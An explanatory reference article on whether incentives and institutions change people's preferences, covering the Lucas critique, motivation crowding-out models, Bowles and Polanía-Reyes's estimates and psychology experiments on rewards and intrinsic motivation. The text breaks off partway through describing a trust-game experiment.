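# Endogenous Preferences and Motivation Crowding-Out: Do Incentives and Institutions Change What People Value?

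## Fixed tastes as an assumption, and two ways it can fail

Economists explain behavior by what people want, what they believe, and what their money, time and circumstances permit. Most policy analysis treats wants as fixed. Researchers who study endogenous preferences ask whether prices, laws and institutions change them. Those who study motivation crowding-out ask the narrower question of whether paying or fining people weakens their existing motives for doing what the payment or fine is meant to encourage.

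*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments, opens with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings at the White House often ran until eight or nine in the evening, when the chairman would propose continuing on Saturday morning, and nobody objected. "We all knew it was important, and we were important," Schelling recalled. After the President ordered overtime pay for anyone who worked on a Saturday, the Saturday meetings almost disappeared.

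Schelling was recalling events from half a century earlier, and his story doesn't show why the Saturday meetings stopped. Overtime made them more expensive for the office that had to pay for it, so chairmen may simply have stopped calling them, as any textbook would predict. That would be a change in constraints. Perhaps the staff took the order as a sign of how the White House saw them, which would be a change in beliefs. Or the money may have changed what they wanted from a Saturday, which would be a change in preferences.

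### What a forecast has to hold fixed

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that determines which of two available options a person picks. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, including what she expects other people and the government to do. Her constraints are her income, the prices she faces, the hours in her day and the rules she lives under. Rosenberg (2009) points out in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that economics cannot easily do without preferences, because preferences and expectations together determine choice.

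Suppose a government is considering a subsidy it has never paid, so nobody has data on how people behave under it. The forecaster has to measure something under the old policy and use it to predict behavior under the new one. The forecast is only as good as the assumption that what was measured does not change. Economists call a quantity policy-invariant, or a deep parameter, if it stays the same when policy changes.

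Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed how easily forecasters pick the wrong quantity. The large macroeconomic models of the day had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

According to the Lucas critique, a model can have an excellent record of forecasting the next quarter and still be worthless for comparing policies. In the models in question, next period's state of the economy, y, depends on its present state, on policy and other outside forces x, on random shocks ε, and on parameters θ, which econometricians estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and held θ fixed. But θ summarizes the decision rules of consumers, firms and workers, who chose those rules based on the policy they expected. Once they understand that the policy has changed, they decide differently, and θ changes.

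In Lucas's consumption example, people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much to them as the stream they expect. An econometrician who sees only past incomes can predict their spending well with a weighted average of those incomes. If the government then announces a permanent supplement, spending immediately rises by that same share of the supplement, but the fitted equation predicts a gradual rise as the supplement enters the average. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.95 and weights that shrink by 30 per cent a period, the equation predicts about a third of the true response in the first period.

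The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as though firms expected it to be permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse has a reason to buy machines now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, and considered a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one. He found that switching it on would raise the desired capital stock about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. He meant this as an order of magnitude, and thought realistic delays in investment would reduce it somewhat.

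People's tastes stay the same in these examples. Lucas makes this explicit in his third case, the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own good rise but cannot tell whether it has become more valuable or all prices are going up. The strength of their response is the product of two numbers. The first reflects how much of the variation in prices is general inflation, which policy can change. The second reflects technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and people's taste for working today rather than tomorrow. Lucas expected this second number to be reasonably stable. The remedy is therefore to estimate tastes and technology, then work out what people with those tastes would do under the new policy.

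Lucas thought this remedy worked only for rules that the public understands. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed the remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman responds by modelling the policymakers' choices as well. This dispute concerns expectations and does not question the assumption that tastes are fixed.

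### The case for stable tastes

A year after Lucas, and with other opponents in mind, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as fixed. They objected to explaining a change in behaviour by a change in taste and stopping there, since such an explanation could fit any change. They proposed to regard tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men", and to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes.

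To make this work, Stigler and Becker treated the household as a small factory. People care about things like the appreciation of music, which they produce from purchases, their own time and their skill. Each has a shadow price, the cost to that household of producing a little more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's account, his taste stays constant, but listening builds up a stock of "consumption capital", so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. The shadow price of appreciation therefore falls, and he consumes more of it.

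Past heroin use instead depletes the stock, so the same euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria falls little as a result, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria from it. A testable implication is that a tax should do little to reduce an addict's use of a harmfully addictive good, but much more to reduce the use of a beneficially addictive one. In the same model's account of custom, older people adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways.

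Stigler and Becker called the thesis an assertion about the world, not something they had proved, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. It is weak by that standard because nobody observes consumption capital directly, and an economist who is free to add unobserved stocks can redescribe almost any change in taste as a change in capital. The redescription also matters less for forecasting than it seems to. If a policy alters what people listen to or practise, it alters their stock of capital, and demand for concert tickets shifts whether one calls the cause a change in taste or a change in capital. Whether measured tastes are in fact stable is an empirical question.

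### Separability and crowding

Schelling's colleagues were giving up their weekends for something other than consumption. Economists use the term social preferences for motives such as altruism, reciprocity, fairness and duty, which lead people to make sacrifices to help others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes define the category broadly enough to include someone who follows a norm because of the kind of person she wants to be, even if she doesn't think about whom breaking it would hurt.

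An economist can accept that such motives exist and still leave them out of the analysis of a tax or subsidy, provided that the motives and the incentive act independently. This assumption is called separability. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía Reyes, 2009), an earlier working paper with the same main title, defines it as the case where the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose a subsidy alone would raise a citizen's contribution to a public project by 10 units, and a stronger sense of duty alone would raise it by 8. Under separability, the two together raise it by 18. If they raise it by only 13, each weakens the other's effect and they are substitutes; if they raise it by 22, they are complements.

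Crowding-out occurs when an incentive weakens a non-monetary motive, so that the incentive's total effect is smaller than its direct effect on costs and benefits. If the direct effect of a subsidy would raise contributions by 10 but they rise by only 6, the subsidy has worked but has also crowded out some of the non-monetary motive. If contributions fall, the crowding-out is strong. Crowding-in is the opposite case, in which contributions rise by more than 10. Either effect may come from the mere presence of an incentive (categorical crowding) or grow with its size (marginal crowding).

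Readers of this literature often miss how weak a condition plain crowding-out is. Bowles and Polanía Reyes complain that researchers take a successful incentive as evidence against crowding-out. Detecting the plain form requires knowing what the incentive would have done if motives were separable. Many experiments don't establish that benchmark, so they can reveal only the strong form.

The claim that payment can damage motives goes back at least to Richard Titmuss's book on blood donation, which persuaded few economists when it appeared. The assumption of separability is older. John Stuart Mill wrote that political economy considers man only as a being who desires wealth, and sets every other motive aside. Setting other motives aside does no harm when a shopper is choosing between apples and oranges, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge. They add that their own evidence comes from games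 about sharing and cooperation, where there are other motives to crowd out, so it cannot show how common the effect is across an economy.

Lucas criticized the assumption that beliefs stay the same when policy changes. Where separability fails, the same criticism applies to preferences. Bowles and Polanía Reyes make this argument in a paper subtitled "A Preference-based Lucas Critique of Public Policy". Kranton (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a review of Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, draws the same parallel, arguing that an analyst of taxes or fines cannot treat preferences as fixed when the policy itself changes them.

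This undermines Lucas's remedy, which is to estimate tastes under the present policy and use them to derive behaviour under the next. If overtime pay changes how much the staff care about their work, the estimate of how much they care holds only for one pay policy, just as θ did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that a planner has to solve for preferences and behaviour together. That is harder but not hopeless, as long as the way preferences respond to incentives is itself stable.

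A value learner is an AI system that infers a person's preferences from choices or feedback and acts on those inferences. Like the forecaster, it relies on tastes being fixed, because preferences estimated before it acts are a sound guide only if its actions don't change them.

### Reversible and lasting changes

People have a range of motives, from spite to generosity, and the situation influences which ones they act on. The same woman may be guarded with a domineering supervisor, calculating in a shop and generous with her neighbours. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call such preferences state-dependent. An incentive is one of the cues people use to judge what situation they are in. For example, few economists give cash to their friends, though they know it lets the recipient choose her own present, because money changes what a gift expresses. If an incentive works in this way, its effect on motives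 ends when the situation reverts. The person's range of motives has not changed, so a forecaster can hope to learn which situations prompt which motives.

Preferences are endogenous when experience or institutions form or alter them and the change outlasts its cause. In this case, an incentive affects how people acquire tastes and norms. People acquire many of these in youth and can keep them for decades, so repealing a policy may not undo its effect. A forecaster therefore needs a theory of how people learn what to value, not just a list of cues.

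Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own diet. As foreigners living in Italy, they ate far more pasta than they had at home. They might have been doing as the Romans do, or they might have come to like it. What they eat back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show which. If they return to arepas and potatoes, the taste for pasta was state-dependent; if they go on eating pasta, their preferences have changed endogenously. (Stigler and Becker would presumably say that the returning pasta-eaters had accumulated pasta capital. The prediction about dinner is the same.)

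Researchers can apply the same test to incentives by removing the payment or fine and seeing whether behaviour goes back. Experiments allow only a limited version of this test because most last a few hours, and Bowles and Polanía Reyes liken acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent rather than to choosing a move in a game. They count crowding that persists after an incentive has gone as consistent with endogenous preferences, but concede in their 2012 survey that other explanations are usually possible.

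A changed belief is the most important of them. When a tax authority announces stiff penalties for underpayment, the public may learn that cheating is common. Some honest taxpayers then start to cheat because they think others do, though they value honesty as much as before. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore distinguish such cases from crowding. Actual cases are seldom so easy to classify. After day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who came late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high when the fine ended. Bowles thinks the fine undermined the parents' sense of obligation to the teachers. Kranton notes a rival reading, that the fine removed the parents' uncertainty about what their lateness cost the centre. Parents would still know this after the fine ended, so a lasting change in behaviour can come from a lasting belief as well as from a lasting taste. Similarly, the traveller who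 still cooks pasta in Bogotá may simply have learned in Italy how to make it properly.

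## Models in which an incentive changes the motive it acts on

Titmuss never explained in economic terms why payment would discourage blood donors. Frey and Jegen (2000) recount in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed his book and saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood. Psychologists were already running experiments on how rewards affect motivation, but economists and psychologists ignored each other's work.

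The economist Bruno Frey later brought them together. He took the idea of intrinsic motivation from the psychologists, who used it to mean doing something for no apparent reward except the activity itself. Intrinsic motivation overlaps with social preferences, but someone who solves puzzles for fun is intrinsically motivated without acting on a social preference. Frey extended the psychologists' claim about rewards to fines, rules and orders, and allowed that outside interventions can strengthen intrinsic motivation as well as weaken it.

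### The price effect and the crowding effect

In Frey and Jegen's version of the theory, an agent such as an employee chooses how well to perform, P. The principal, who wants the work done, chooses the strength of an intervention, E. The agent's benefit B rises with performance at a falling rate, and her cost C rises at an increasing rate. She performs up to the point where one more unit would cost her as much as it brings her. If the principal then strengthens the intervention slightly, her performance changes by

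dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP).

The denominator is always positive because marginal costs rise and marginal benefits fall, so the sign depends on the numerator. C_PE is the intervention's effect on the marginal cost of performing. A bonus or a threat lowers that cost relative to shirking, so C_PE is negative and raises performance. This is the price effect. B_PE is the intervention's effect on the marginal benefit, which includes any satisfaction the agent takes in the work. Standard theory sets B_PE to zero. If it is negative, the intervention crowds out motivation, and performance falls whenever B_PE is larger in magnitude than C_PE.

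Frey and Jegen also draw this as a supply curve. A higher reward moves the worker up along the curve but also shifts the whole curve to the left, and the shift may lower her effort by more than the movement along the curve raises it. Once her intrinsic motivation is gone, further increases in pay raise her effort as usual. A small reward can therefore produce less effort than either a large one or none.

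A theory in which an intervention can either crowd out or crowd in motivation is hard to refute. Frey and Jegen narrow it by predicting that an intervention crowds out motivation if people perceive it as controlling and crowds it in if they perceive it as supportive. A controlling intervention damages people's sense of deciding for themselves and suggests that nobody had noticed their commitment. Researchers can test these predictions only if they find out how people perceive a bonus before seeing what it does to their effort, because otherwise they can label any bonus that fails as controlling.

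Frey applied the idea to constitutions. David Hume had recommended designing government as though every man were a knave, but conceded that this is false in fact. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that laws which express distrust may destroy citizens' and politicians' goodwill towards the state. He thinks a constitution must deter exploitation but should otherwise convey trust. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a later reply, holds that politics makes people knaves under any constitution, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. In Frey's notation, the two sides disagree about the sign of B_PE.

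Frey and Jegen say that crowding theory "involves shifts in individual preferences", but their equation doesn't require such shifts. A bonus can lower the marginal benefit a worker gets from a task by making her like it less, or by leading her to suspect that it is duller than she thought.

### The presence and the size of an incentive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use a more specific model, which separates categorical from marginal crowding. Identical citizens each choose a contribution, a, to a public project. Every unit that anyone contributes is worth φ to each citizen. Contributing costs g(a), which rises ever more steeply, and the government pays a subsidy of s per unit. The citizen also values each unit she gives by an amount v, for reasons unrelated to her material payoff. With A standing for the sum of all contributions, her utility is

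u = φA − g(a) + as + av.

Under separability v would be a constant. Here it depends on the subsidy:

v = λ0(1 + 1{s>0}λc + sλm).

The baseline λ0 is the strength of her social preferences when there is no subsidy. The term 1{s>0} is a switch, equal to 1 if there is any subsidy and 0 if there is none. Categorical crowding, λc, is the proportion by which the mere presence of a subsidy changes her values, and marginal crowding, λm, is the further change for each unit of subsidy. Either may be positive or negative. She contributes up to the point where the last unit costs her what it brings her:

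g′(a*) = φ + s + λ0(1 + 1{s>0}λc + sλm).

With the simple cost function g(a) = a²/2, the marginal cost g′(a) is just a, so the right-hand side is her contribution. Introducing a subsidy where there was none changes it by s + λ0(λc + sλm), which for each unit of subsidy comes to

1 + λ0(λc/s + λm).

The 1 is the direct effect, and the rest is the effect on her values. Crowding-out occurs if the total is below 1, and strong crowding-out if it is below 0. If crowding is only categorical, the subsidy backfires when it is smaller than −λ0λc, the amount of motivation that its presence destroys, and raising it above that amount solves the problem. If crowding is only marginal, the subsidy backfires when λ0λm is below −1, and raising it makes the problem worse.

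If φ is 20 and λ0 is 10, a citizen contributes 30 without a subsidy. Under separability, a subsidy of 6 would raise this to 36. If the subsidy's presence removes 30 per cent of her social motive (λc = −0.3), she contributes 20 + 6 + 7 = 33. An official who compares 33 with 30 will correctly report that the subsidy worked, but the increase is half what it would have been had her social motive not changed. A subsidy of 2 would have removed the same share of her social motive and reduced her contribution to 29.

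The official also can't tell from the figure of 33 which kind of crowding took place, because marginal crowding of λm = −0.05 produces the same contribution at a subsidy of 6. But at a subsidy of 12, the citizen contributes 39 under categorical crowding and 36 under marginal crowding. An experiment therefore needs at least two levels of the incentive, a condition with none, and a prediction of what selfish people would do at each.

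Both crowding terms are multiplied by λ0, so the subsidy can crowd out much more motivation in a public-spirited citizen than in a wholly selfish one, who has none to lose. The formula also assumes that v returns to λ0 if the subsidy is withdrawn, which makes this a model of state-dependent preferences.

### An estimate from one experiment

An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala meets these requirements. They had 192 German students play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common project. In some conditions the highest contributor received a low bonus (12) or a high one (60). Selfish players would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with the low one and 50 with the high one. The students contributed 37.04, 38.27 and 53.12 on average.

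Bowles and Polanía-Reyes attribute the 12.04 units above the selfish prediction in the first condition to social preferences. Between the low and the high bonus, contributions rose by 0.31 for each unit of bonus, compared with 0.42 under separability, so marginal crowding reduced the incentive's effect by about 26 per cent. They then extend the line through the two bonus averages back to a bonus of almost zero, where the predicted contribution is 34.55 units. Students gave 37.04 units when there was no bonus. The difference of 2.49 units is the paper's estimate of categorical crowding, equal to 21 per cent of the 12.04 units attributed to social preferences.

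The high bonus raised contributions by 43 per cent, but only to about 3 units above the level predicted for selfish participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the social motive had disappeared, and the bonus more than made up for the loss.

The figure of 21 per cent is fragile. It depends on where a straight line through only two points meets the axis, and with two points the experiment could not show whether the true relationship bends. If the average contribution under the low bonus had been one unit higher or lower, the same method would have put categorical crowding at 10 or 31 per cent respectively. Contributions under the low bonus did not differ significantly from those under no bonus. The method also attributes every unit above the selfish prediction to social preferences, although some players may have misjudged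 which contribution would earn them the most. A prize for the top contributor also makes players compete with one another, unlike a subsidy on every unit. The finding that the bonus did less than separability predicts is better supported than the division of that shortfall into two parts.

### Payment as information

A reward can weaken motivation even when nobody's tastes change. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suppose that a principal knows how unpleasant a task is, while the agent has only a rough private impression of it. If the agent tries, she succeeds with probability θ, and success gives her V plus any bonus b. She tries if θ(V + b) is at least the cost of effort she expects.

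The principal would rather not pay, so he offers little when he knows the task is pleasant, because he can expect the agent to have some sense of that already. He offers more when he knows it is unpleasant, because he expects her to be reluctant. The agent understands this, so a generous bonus raises her estimate of how unpleasant the task is.

Suppose an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, success is worth 20 to her, and she expects a cost of 8. The task's expected value is 10, so she does it for a net gain of 2. A bonus of 6 for success raises the expected value to 13 but leads her to revise the expected cost to 10.5. Her net gain is now 2.5, so the bonus has barely increased her willingness to do the task. When the bonus ends, the expected value returns to 10, she still expects a cost of 10.5, and she stops. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such rewards encourage effort only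 weakly while they last and discourage it once they end. A reward can also discourage the agent if it suggests that the principal doubts her ability or drive.

Their second model, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), concerns what other people learn about a person from her actions. Each person has some taste for doing good and some taste for money, but observers see only what she does and what she was paid for it. She would like them to think she is generous and not greedy, so her reasons for giving blood are her generosity, the payment and the effect on her reputation.

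Payment weakens the third reason, because an observer can no longer tell whether a donor is unusually kind or unusually fond of money. If the two tastes are independent and follow normal distributions, the share of a donor's unusual eagerness that observers credit to generosity is

ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²),

where y is the payment, σ_a measures how widely people differ in generosity, and σ_y how widely they differ in their taste for money. With equal spreads, observers credit all of it to generosity when there is no payment, 80 per cent at a payment of 0.5, and half at a payment of 1. They attribute the rest to a love of money, which does her reputation further harm. If people care enough about reputation, a higher payment can reduce donations over some range. The effect should weaken when nobody is watching, although Bénabou and Tirole allow a person to be her own audience.

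Preferences stay fixed in both models. In the 2003 model, the agent updates her belief about the task. In the 2006 model, the donor wants esteem as much as before but gets less of it for the same deed, because observers interpret the deed differently. Lucas's remedy would still work in both cases, since a forecaster who had measured people's tastes, including their taste for esteem, could predict how they would respond to an untried payment.

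Bowles and Polanía-Reyes nevertheless list "bad news" among the mechanisms behind state-dependent preferences. This is reasonable if the news concerns the principal. A worker who learns that her employer distrusts her may feel less goodwill towards him, and her goodwill is a motive. If she learns only that the job is tedious, her preferences don't change. The λ formula cannot separate these cases, so an estimate of λc = −0.2 could reflect lost goodwill, lost esteem or a lower opinion of the task. Researchers need other experiments to determine which.

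### How incentives could change what a population learns to value

Lasting changes in preference require a different kind of model. Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles built one, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe in their survey. Its population has two types of people, Civics and Homo economicus. Civics contribute to a public good at a cost g and receive a subsidy s that covers part of that cost. Homo economicus types don't contribute and receive no subsidy. People occasionally reconsider which type to be, and the model tracks p, the share who are Civics.

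Three forces change this share. People copy those who are doing better materially, which favours Homo economicus as long as the subsidy is smaller than the cost. They also copy whichever type seems more common, an assumption Hwang and Bowles base on psychologists' finding that people come to like what they see often. Finally, schools, families and churches convert a fraction γ of Homo economicus to the civic type each period.

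The subsidy makes being a Civic less expensive, but it also makes Civics harder to recognise. When an incentive is in force, an onlooker may think that a contributor did it for the money, or may assume that everyone in such a situation is out for himself. The share of Civics that people perceive is therefore

p̃ = p(1 + 1{s>0}Λc + sΛm),

in which Λc and Λm are zero or negative. They play the same roles as the small lambdas above, but they describe a misperception of other people instead of a change in one's own motives. The population stops changing when the pull of conformity exactly balances the other two forces:

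(p̃ − ½) · α/(1 − α) = β(g − s) − γ/(2p).

Here α is the weight of conformity in people's choices, and β is the weight of material payoffs relative to socialization. The left-hand side favours Civics if they appear to be in the majority. The right-hand side is the material disadvantage of being a Civic, minus the help Civics get from socialization.

The following numbers were invented for this reference as an illustration. Let α = 1/3, β = 1, g = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, with Λm = 0 throughout.

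| Subsidy | Misperception, Λc | Share of Civics in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.34 |

When people's perceptions are accurate, the subsidy raises the civic share by 15 percentage points. If they overlook a fifth of the Civics, it raises the share by less than half as much, and if they overlook three fifths, it lowers it slightly, from 0.347 to 0.344. For these values, a subsidy of 0.1 does harm only if people overlook more than about 58 per cent of the Civics. A smaller subsidy is riskier because it brings less material help while its mere presence does the same damage. A subsidy of 0.02 does harm once people overlook about 12 per cent.

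The damage also grows with the number of Civics who can be misjudged. Hwang and Bowles conclude that an incentive does less good where schools and families already succeed in raising public-spirited people, so incentives and socialization are substitutes.

In the illustration, the subsidy's effect on preferences is temporary. Without the subsidy, the only equilibrium is at 0.35, so the population drifts back to it after the subsidy ends. The effect outlasts the subsidy because people change type only occasionally, perhaps over decades. A permanent change would need a second stable equilibrium in which the population could remain.

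The weakest part of the model is the misperception. In the illustration, a Civic pays 0.5 to contribute and gets 0.1 back, so an onlooker who compared the two would know that she wasn't doing it for the money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that money is a convincing explanation only when the subsidy exceeds the cost. For a partial subsidy, the model has to rely on the looser idea that people see selfishness wherever they see incentives. Observers could also make the opposite mistake and credit someone who contributes for the money with civic spirit, but Hwang and Bowles assume that this mistake matters less.

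### What a planner should do about crowding

*Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) shows that governments should not necessarily use incentives less where incentives crowd out motives, although Titmuss's followers usually conclude that they should. The paper compares a naive planner, who assumes that incentives don't affect motives (separability), with a sophisticated planner, who knows about crowding.

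The clearest case is a fixed target, such as a given number of people who have trained in first aid. Let D be the subsidy that would reach the target under separability. With marginal crowding, the planner has to pay D/(1 + λ0λm) instead. If crowding halves the effect of each unit of subsidy, she needs twice as many units. If λ0λm is −1 or lower, no subsidy can reach the target and she should offer none. Categorical crowding can be added to the formula, and she then has to pay

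s = (D − λ0λc) / (1 + λ0λm).

The subsidy needed to bring the citizen who gave 30 units up to a target of 36 would be 6 under separability, 9 with the categorical crowding assumed above, and 12 with the marginal crowding.

When a planner weighs benefits against costs and has no fixed target, crowding-out affects the best subsidy in two opposing ways. It makes each unit of subsidy less effective, which is a reason to use less. It also reduces the supply of the public good, which makes extra contributions worth more if the first units of the good are the most valuable. Bowles and Hwang simulate 10,000 citizens and a project with steeply diminishing returns. The best subsidy is 0.671 under separability, where there is no crowding. It rises to a maximum of 0.771 when crowding destroys 91 per cent of the subsidy's effect on behaviour, then drops to zero as the loss approaches 100 per cent. If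 returns do not diminish, the best subsidy falls steadily as crowding gets worse.

In this example, crowding justifies a larger incentive, but the increase is about 15 per cent at most, and only where crowding is extreme. The larger incentive does not restore the contributions lost to crowding. When crowding destroys 90 per cent of the incentive's effect, the planner pays a higher subsidy than she would without crowding and gets contributions of 0.024 per person instead of 0.215.

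*Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) shows that a shortage of the public good is more likely to justify a larger subsidy when crowding-out is categorical, meaning that the mere presence of the subsidy lowers contributions but each further unit of it is still fully effective. In the paper's numerical example, the best subsidy rises with the loss caused by its presence, until that loss reaches about 57 per cent of the social motive. Beyond that point, the planner does better to pay no subsidy and keep the motive. She has less reason to raise the subsidy if she has another instrument that doesn't crowd anything out, such as publicity about civic duty.

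The planner's choice also depends on whether she counts it as a cost when a subsidy reduces the pleasure people take in giving. An earlier draft, Bowles and Hwang (2007), *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, found that a planner who does should always use incentives less under crowding-out. The published article no longer claims that this always holds, since sufficiently steep diminishing returns can outweigh the lost pleasure. Hwang and Bowles (2014) leave the lost pleasure out of their main calculation. They question whether a government should necessarily try to satisfy the preferences that explain what people do. They compare the loss to an addict's reduced exhilaration, which they would not count as a cost of treating him, though they grant that a thoroughgoing utilitarian might.

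The right policy is most sensitive to the degree of crowding when crowding is severe. The planner with a target needs five times the naive subsidy if crowding removes 80 per cent of the subsidy's effect and ten times if it removes 90 per cent, but should offer no subsidy if it removes the whole effect. She would need to know the crowding parameters far more precisely than anyone can estimate them from the averages of two groups of students.

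## Laboratory experiments on rewards, fines and control

Around 1970, most psychologists expected people to do more of an activity while they were rewarded for it, then return to their old level after the rewards stopped. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, thought that people who had enjoyed the activity to begin with would end up doing less of it than before. He reported three tests of this idea in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

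### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

In the first, 24 undergraduates worked on Soma puzzles, in which the player fits three-dimensional pieces together to match a picture. Each student came for three sessions on separate days. During the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The student could continue with the puzzles, read a magazine or do nothing, while an observer secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles. Psychologists still use this free-choice measure of intrinsic motivation, which is the time people spend on an activity when they believe they are alone, have other things to do and expect no reward.

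In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved. In the third, the experimenter told them the money had run out. The other group never heard about money. The paid students spent much less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first. The unpaid students' interest also declined, but by less. Even Richard Ryan, Deci's long-standing collaborator, says in *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) that the sample was far too small by modern standards and the result was only marginally significant.

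Deci then studied two teams of four who wrote headlines on different shifts at a college newspaper. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then stopped. Over the following weeks, the team that had never been paid kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved. This is weak evidence, because this part of *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* had only eight participants, and any other difference between the teams would look like an effect of pay. Deci also assumed that people who enjoy writing headlines write them quickly, though they might spend longer on them to make them good.

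In the third experiment, Deci used the puzzles again but replaced the money with praise. The students who were praised stayed interested, while the others' interest declined. Deci explained the difference by arguing that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. He thought praise made people feel they were good at the task, while payment made them feel that someone else was directing them. Frey later drew a similar distinction between supportive and controlling interventions.

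Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better-controlled test in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how the children spent their free time. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9 per cent of that time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise.

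The children who received the certificate as a surprise did not lose interest, so the damage came from agreeing to draw for a reward rather than from the reward itself. Lepper and his colleagues called this overjustification, meaning that a child who has drawn for a prize concludes that the prize was her reason for drawing. On this account her view of her own motives has changed, while on Deci's she has lost some of her sense of autonomy. Free-choice time would fall in either case, so measuring it can't distinguish between the two accounts. In support of Deci's, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite later work by Lepper, which found that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines reduce interest in much the same way as money does.

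Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied helping, which is closer to social preferences than solving puzzles or drawing. Children under two eagerly helped an adult retrieve an out-of-reach object, but they helped 40 per cent less after the experimenters rewarded them with a toy. Concern for reputation is unlikely to explain the drop in children so young.

### Which rewards reduce interest

Other psychologists ran dozens of similar experiments, with mixed results. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 of them and concluded that rewards do not, in general, reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a loss only when people expected a tangible reward and received it just for doing the task. They considered this loss minimal and unimportant for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) reject that conclusion in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, arguing that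 the analysis behind it was seriously flawed.

The same three psychologists had already published a rival analysis of 128 studies, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999). Its main estimates, in standard deviations, are below.

| Reward | Effect on free-choice time | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
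| Tangible, for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing it well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the measure follows a normal distribution, an effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group, and an effect of −0.15 puts her at about the 44th. Tangible rewards did more harm to children than to college students, and praise helped children less.

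The teams disagreed partly over which experiments to average. Cameron and Pierce had combined dull tasks with interesting ones, which pulls the average towards zero because people have little interest in a dull task to lose. Deci's team also objected to their excluding extreme results as outliers. The dispute also reflected different purposes. A teacher considering gold stars wants to know their effect across all lessons, including dull ones, but a test of Deci's theory has to use activities that people enjoy.

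In 2001, Cameron and Pierce, now working with Katherine Banko, analyzed dull and interesting tasks separately. Rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, praise helped, but tangible rewards did harm if people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. By then the two sides agreed on much, but they still disagreed about rewards for doing well, which in Cameron's analysis either raised motivation or left it unchanged. People who earn such a reward learn that they are good at the task, but the reward also puts them under pressure. Experimenters have often given every participant the full prize, but outside the laboratory many people try for a prize and don't get it.

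Tangible rewards reduced reported interest by less than half as much as they reduced free-choice time. Someone who has just been working for money may still like puzzles as much as ever but put one down because she wants a rest or is annoyed that the pay has stopped. But people may also tell an experimenter they are interested just to be polite. The free-choice figures are therefore an uncertain measure of how much people's tastes have changed.

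These results concern what happens after a reward stops, but most employers keep paying. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 studies of performance at school, at work and in other settings. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives, but it did so less strongly when the incentives depended directly on performance. This pattern fits crowding-out, but the evidence is largely correlational.

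### What a threat tells people about the person who makes it

Economists usually study crowding-out in games played for money, where one player's choice affects another's earnings. In an experiment described by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had 238 German students play a trust game. An investor sent some of his money to a trustee and stated how much he wanted back. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned as much as she liked. In one version, the investor could either threaten to fine the trustee if she returned less than he asked or decline to use the fine, and she knew which he had chosen.

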